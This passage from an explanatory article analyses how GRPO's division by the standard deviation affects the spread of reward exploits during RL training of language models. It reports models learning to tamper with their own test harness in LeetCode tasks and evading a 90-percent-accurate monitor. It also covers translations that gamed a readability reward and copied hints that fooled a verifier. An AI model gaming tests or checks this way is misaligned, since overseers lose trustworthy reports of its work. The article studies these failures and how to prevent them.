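| 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.47% | 44 |
| 1.56% | 18 |
| 7.81% | 11 |

The rarest word was "Tuesday", which has no natural place in such a story. Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits spread slowly but are not safe. All the percentages are consistent with counts out of 640 responses, in which case 0.16 percent would be a single occurrence, and the true starting rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

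Prime Intellect doesn't give the advantage formula for these runs. It invites others to run similar experiments on its hosted training service, which uses its prime-rl library, according to *What is Lab*. As of November 2026, the library's documentation gives the default advantage as the reward minus the group mean, "without std normalization". If the May runs used the same default, a word that appeared once in several hundred responses spread to almost half of them without the extra amplification that GRPO gives a lone success when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A rare exploit then wouldn't need that division to take over, although the division might still make the takeover faster.

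The forest story was also a favorable setting for a rare exploit. Training used a single prompt, so no other problem affected the model's weights, and the prompt had no other writing requirements to compete with the secret word.

Further runs added such requirements by asking for short texts that met up to nine formal rules, like a fixed number of sentences. The secret word stayed the same while the visible part of the reward changed.

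| Visible reward | How the visible score behaved | Steps until half of responses had the word |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The secret word spread fastest when the model couldn't solve the visible task, as expected if hard problems favor exploits. But it also spread sooner on tasks the model always solved than on those where it was still improving, whereas easy problems seemed to protect the model in the judge experiment. This is probably because a response that fools a judge replaces an honest answer and has to outscore it, while a secret word adds to whatever score the response already has. A response containing the word is therefore above average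 even when every response solves the task. Prime Intellect gives only one figure per setting, so the order of the middle rows could change if the runs were repeated.

Prime Intellect explains the pattern as competition between the two rewards, with more of the update going to the secret word when the visible reward offers little to learn. But if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the two rewards add, and the average push toward the word doesn't depend on the visible reward. Any competition must then come from something else. Adam could cause it, because it keeps the overall step at roughly the same size, so a stronger push from the visible reward leaves a smaller share for the word. Dividing by the standard deviation would have a similar effect, so the result is compatible with either formula.

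The secret word spread fastest when about half of the responses contained it. The variance of its reward within groups peaked when 34 to 58 percent of responses contained the word, within two steps of when that share rose above 50 percent and stayed there. This matches the algebra, in which an evenly split group gets the largest update.

### An exploit in coding problems

A third experiment is closer to the lookup-table example. Its training set contained 992 medium or hard LeetCode problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about 20 percent of them on average. A flaw in the grading setup let a submitted program interfere with its own tests. The prompt didn't mention the flaw, and the untrained model exploited it, or tried to, in only 0.09 percent of its responses.

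Training used GRPO with advantages divided by the standard deviation, groups of 16, and 256 rollouts per step. In every run without a safeguard, the exploit emerged within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79 percent of responses to new problems were exploits, and another 14 percent solved the problem but also tried to interfere with the tests. The exploit rate of a model trained on the same problems without the flaw stayed near zero.

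At the starting rate, a batch of 256 contains 0.23 attempts on average, or about one every four steps. That would come to only 18 attempts by step 80, so the exploit must have become more common well before it was obvious. Its starting exposure was at most about an eighth of 1.92, the lowest value at which any pattern took hold in the main runs with judges. The coding runs also used a learning rate 70 times as high as those runs, although they trained only a small set of added weights, which usually calls for a higher rate. The 1.92 threshold clearly depends on the setup and is not a general safety margin.

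The exploit was so rare that the first times it worked on problems the model could not solve, it was almost certainly the only success among the attempts at that problem. These runs match the mechanism in the lookup-table example better than any others here. But they do not show that the division was responsible, because every run used it.

One failed safeguard shows how relative scoring can favor an exploit. A correct program earned 3 points plus 0.5 for formatting. A monitor, deliberately set to 90 percent accuracy, removed the 3 points from programs it identified as exploits. An exploit therefore scored 0.5 if caught, the same as an ordinary failure, and 3.5 if missed. On a problem the model could not solve, a caught exploit was at no disadvantage to the other attempts, while a missed one received the full advantage of a success. The exploit took over in one of the three runs with this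 monitor.

A larger penalty that pushed caught exploits below honest failures would probably have prevented this. It would not have to be much larger, because the size of the gap does not affect the advantage GRPO assigns when all the other attempts score the same.

### Larger groups and no division in translation

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. A translation can score well on readability by leaving out difficult content, and one model eventually wrote English instead of Japanese. The accuracy score falls when this happens, so a rise in readability alongside a fall in accuracy indicates an exploit.

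GRPO raised readability from 0.70 to 0.77, 0.83 and 0.87 with groups of 2, 4 and 6, respectively. Accuracy started at 0.66 and ended at 0.67, 0.65 and 0.64. Larger groups therefore exploited the readability score more. This agrees with the calculation that the expected pull toward an exploit grows with group size under GRPO, but the support is weak because the rewards were continuous, so the exploit was not a lone success among identical failures. Also, if all three runs made the same number of passes through the prompts, the run with groups of 6 had three times as many rollouts to learn from as the run with groups of 2.

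Ichihara and colleagues also trained models without dividing by the standard deviation and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The table gives the accuracy scores for translation into Japanese and Chinese.

| Task and model | Before training | GRPO | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Japanese, Qwen | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Japanese, Llama | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
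| Chinese, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Chinese, Llama | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Without the division, accuracy held up better in four of the five cases. In the fifth, both methods failed badly. The share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7 percent before training to 68.7 percent with GRPO and 70.7 percent without the division.

This is the most direct evidence that the division can encourage exploits, though the reason probably has little to do with lone successes. The likely reason is that the division changes how strongly the rewards count against the penalty for drifting from the original model, which the trainer doesn't divide. Within a group, the division multiplies both rewards by the same number, so it can't change which of them counts for more. Ichihara and colleagues prove that in large groups the reward that varies most dominates the advantage under both methods.

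The reward scales fit this explanation. The Japanese readability scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across test translations, and dividing by a number that size multiplies the rewards by about five. The Chinese scores had a standard deviation mostly between 1 and 1.5, so dividing would change little. If the spread within training groups was similar, dropping the division should have restrained the models on the Japanese task and made little difference on the Chinese one, which is roughly what happened.

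Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward separately before adding them. Like GRPO, it divides by standard deviations, yet it kept accuracy at or above its starting level in all five cases. In a further test, they standardized each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation from an earlier dataset, which also avoided the exploit. They conclude that a sensible scale for each reward matters more than normalizing within the group.

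### When the division shrinks the advantage

In one comparison, GRPO resisted an exploit better than an algorithm without the division. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, used a deliberately absurd reward to train models to answer questions about images. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, partial matches earned 1, and almost everything else earned −1, whether or not the question was harmful. A larger model then judged how many responses were exploits.

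| Model size | GRPO | Leave-one-out | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 48–53% | 67–68% | 67.2% |
| 4 billion | 48–53% | 67–68% | 48.5% |
| 8 billion | 48–53% | 67–68% | 45.5% |

For GRPO and leave-one-out training, the table repeats the range across all three sizes. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards, and the arithmetic partly supports this. They trained with the Swift library, and Swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* explains that the library's leave-one-out method does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of 8 rollouts earns 5 and the rest earn −1, the successful rollout's advantage is 6 with leave-one-out and about 2.5 with GRPO.

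Relative to other groups, however, GRPO still favors the lone success. If four of the eight rollouts earn 5, each of those four gets an advantage of 3.43 with leave-one-out and 0.94 with GRPO. A lone success therefore gets 1.75 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group under leave-one-out, and 2.65 times under GRPO. The difference in overall scale is what protects GRPO, and Adam would gradually cancel it.

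DAPO divides by the standard deviation just as GRPO does, so it also caps the reward. The cap was not enough for the smallest model, which did as badly with DAPO as with leave-one-out training, even though DAPO's averaging over tokens should also have weakened such a short exploit. At the two larger sizes, DAPO did about as well as GRPO, so the cap may still have helped there.

Leave-one-out training also subtracted the penalty for drifting from the original model from the reward, whereas GRPO added it to the loss after normalizing the rewards. When rewards are 6 points apart, the same penalty coefficient restrains GRPO more. GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward, and all methods trained for the same two passes over the data, so some of its resistance to the exploit may have disappeared with longer training.

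None of this would protect a model trained with an ordinary pass-or-fail verifier. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks advantages only when the standard deviation is above 1. With 0/1 rewards it is always well below 1, so the division enlarges the advantages and the comparison reverses.

### Takeover by a common exploit

An exploit can displace correct solutions even when it is common. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace every digit in a sequence according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint always earned the reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct responses, 30 percent exploits and 40 percent failures.

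After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. At the start, if the model reproduced the mixture, about 60 percent of rollouts would have earned a reward. In a large group, each rewarded rollout would get an advantage of $\sqrt{0.4/0.6}$, or about 0.82, whether or not it used the exploit. The model came to rely on the exploit even without an unusually large advantage, probably because copying a hint is easier to learn than applying the rules.

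Moya and colleagues derive when this happens for training on the exact average gradient. Let $p$ be the fraction of responses that the verifier accepts, $h$ the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits, and $z$ the log-odds of $h$. With $\bar s$ for the average gradient of each kind of response,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Bigl[(\bar s_{\text{exploit}}-\bar s_{\text{honest}})\cdot(\bar s_{\text{honest}}-\bar s_{\text{fail}}) + h\,\|\bar s_{\text{exploit}}-\bar s_{\text{honest}}\|^2\Bigr].$$

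The first term in the brackets is positive when learning to succeed honestly also makes exploits more likely, and negative when it makes them less likely. The second term is never negative and grows with $h$, because exploits that are already common supply more of the training signal. When an exploit is rare, the second term is close to zero, so the exploit's share of the successes grows only if the first term is positive.

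This derivation omits the division by the standard deviation. On a single problem, including it would replace $p(1-p)$ with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and leave the bracketed terms unchanged. This would change how fast exploits replace honest solutions, but not whether they do. Across several problems, the division could also change the outcome by giving more weight to problems where exploits are the main source of reward.

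In simulations with small artificial policies, how correctness changed during training depended on the share of accepted responses that were exploits at the start. When that share was 10 percent, correctness rose throughout the recorded training. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the start.

Moya and colleagues also prove that it is impossible, in general, to tell which accepted responses are exploits from the verifier's rewards and the rest of the training record. An advantage formula that uses only those rewards therefore cannot, in general, separate exploits from correct responses, with or without the division. In the digit task, they added a correction based on whether some accepted responses were actually correct. Checking a random quarter of the accepted responses was enough to bring the model to 95.2 percent correct.
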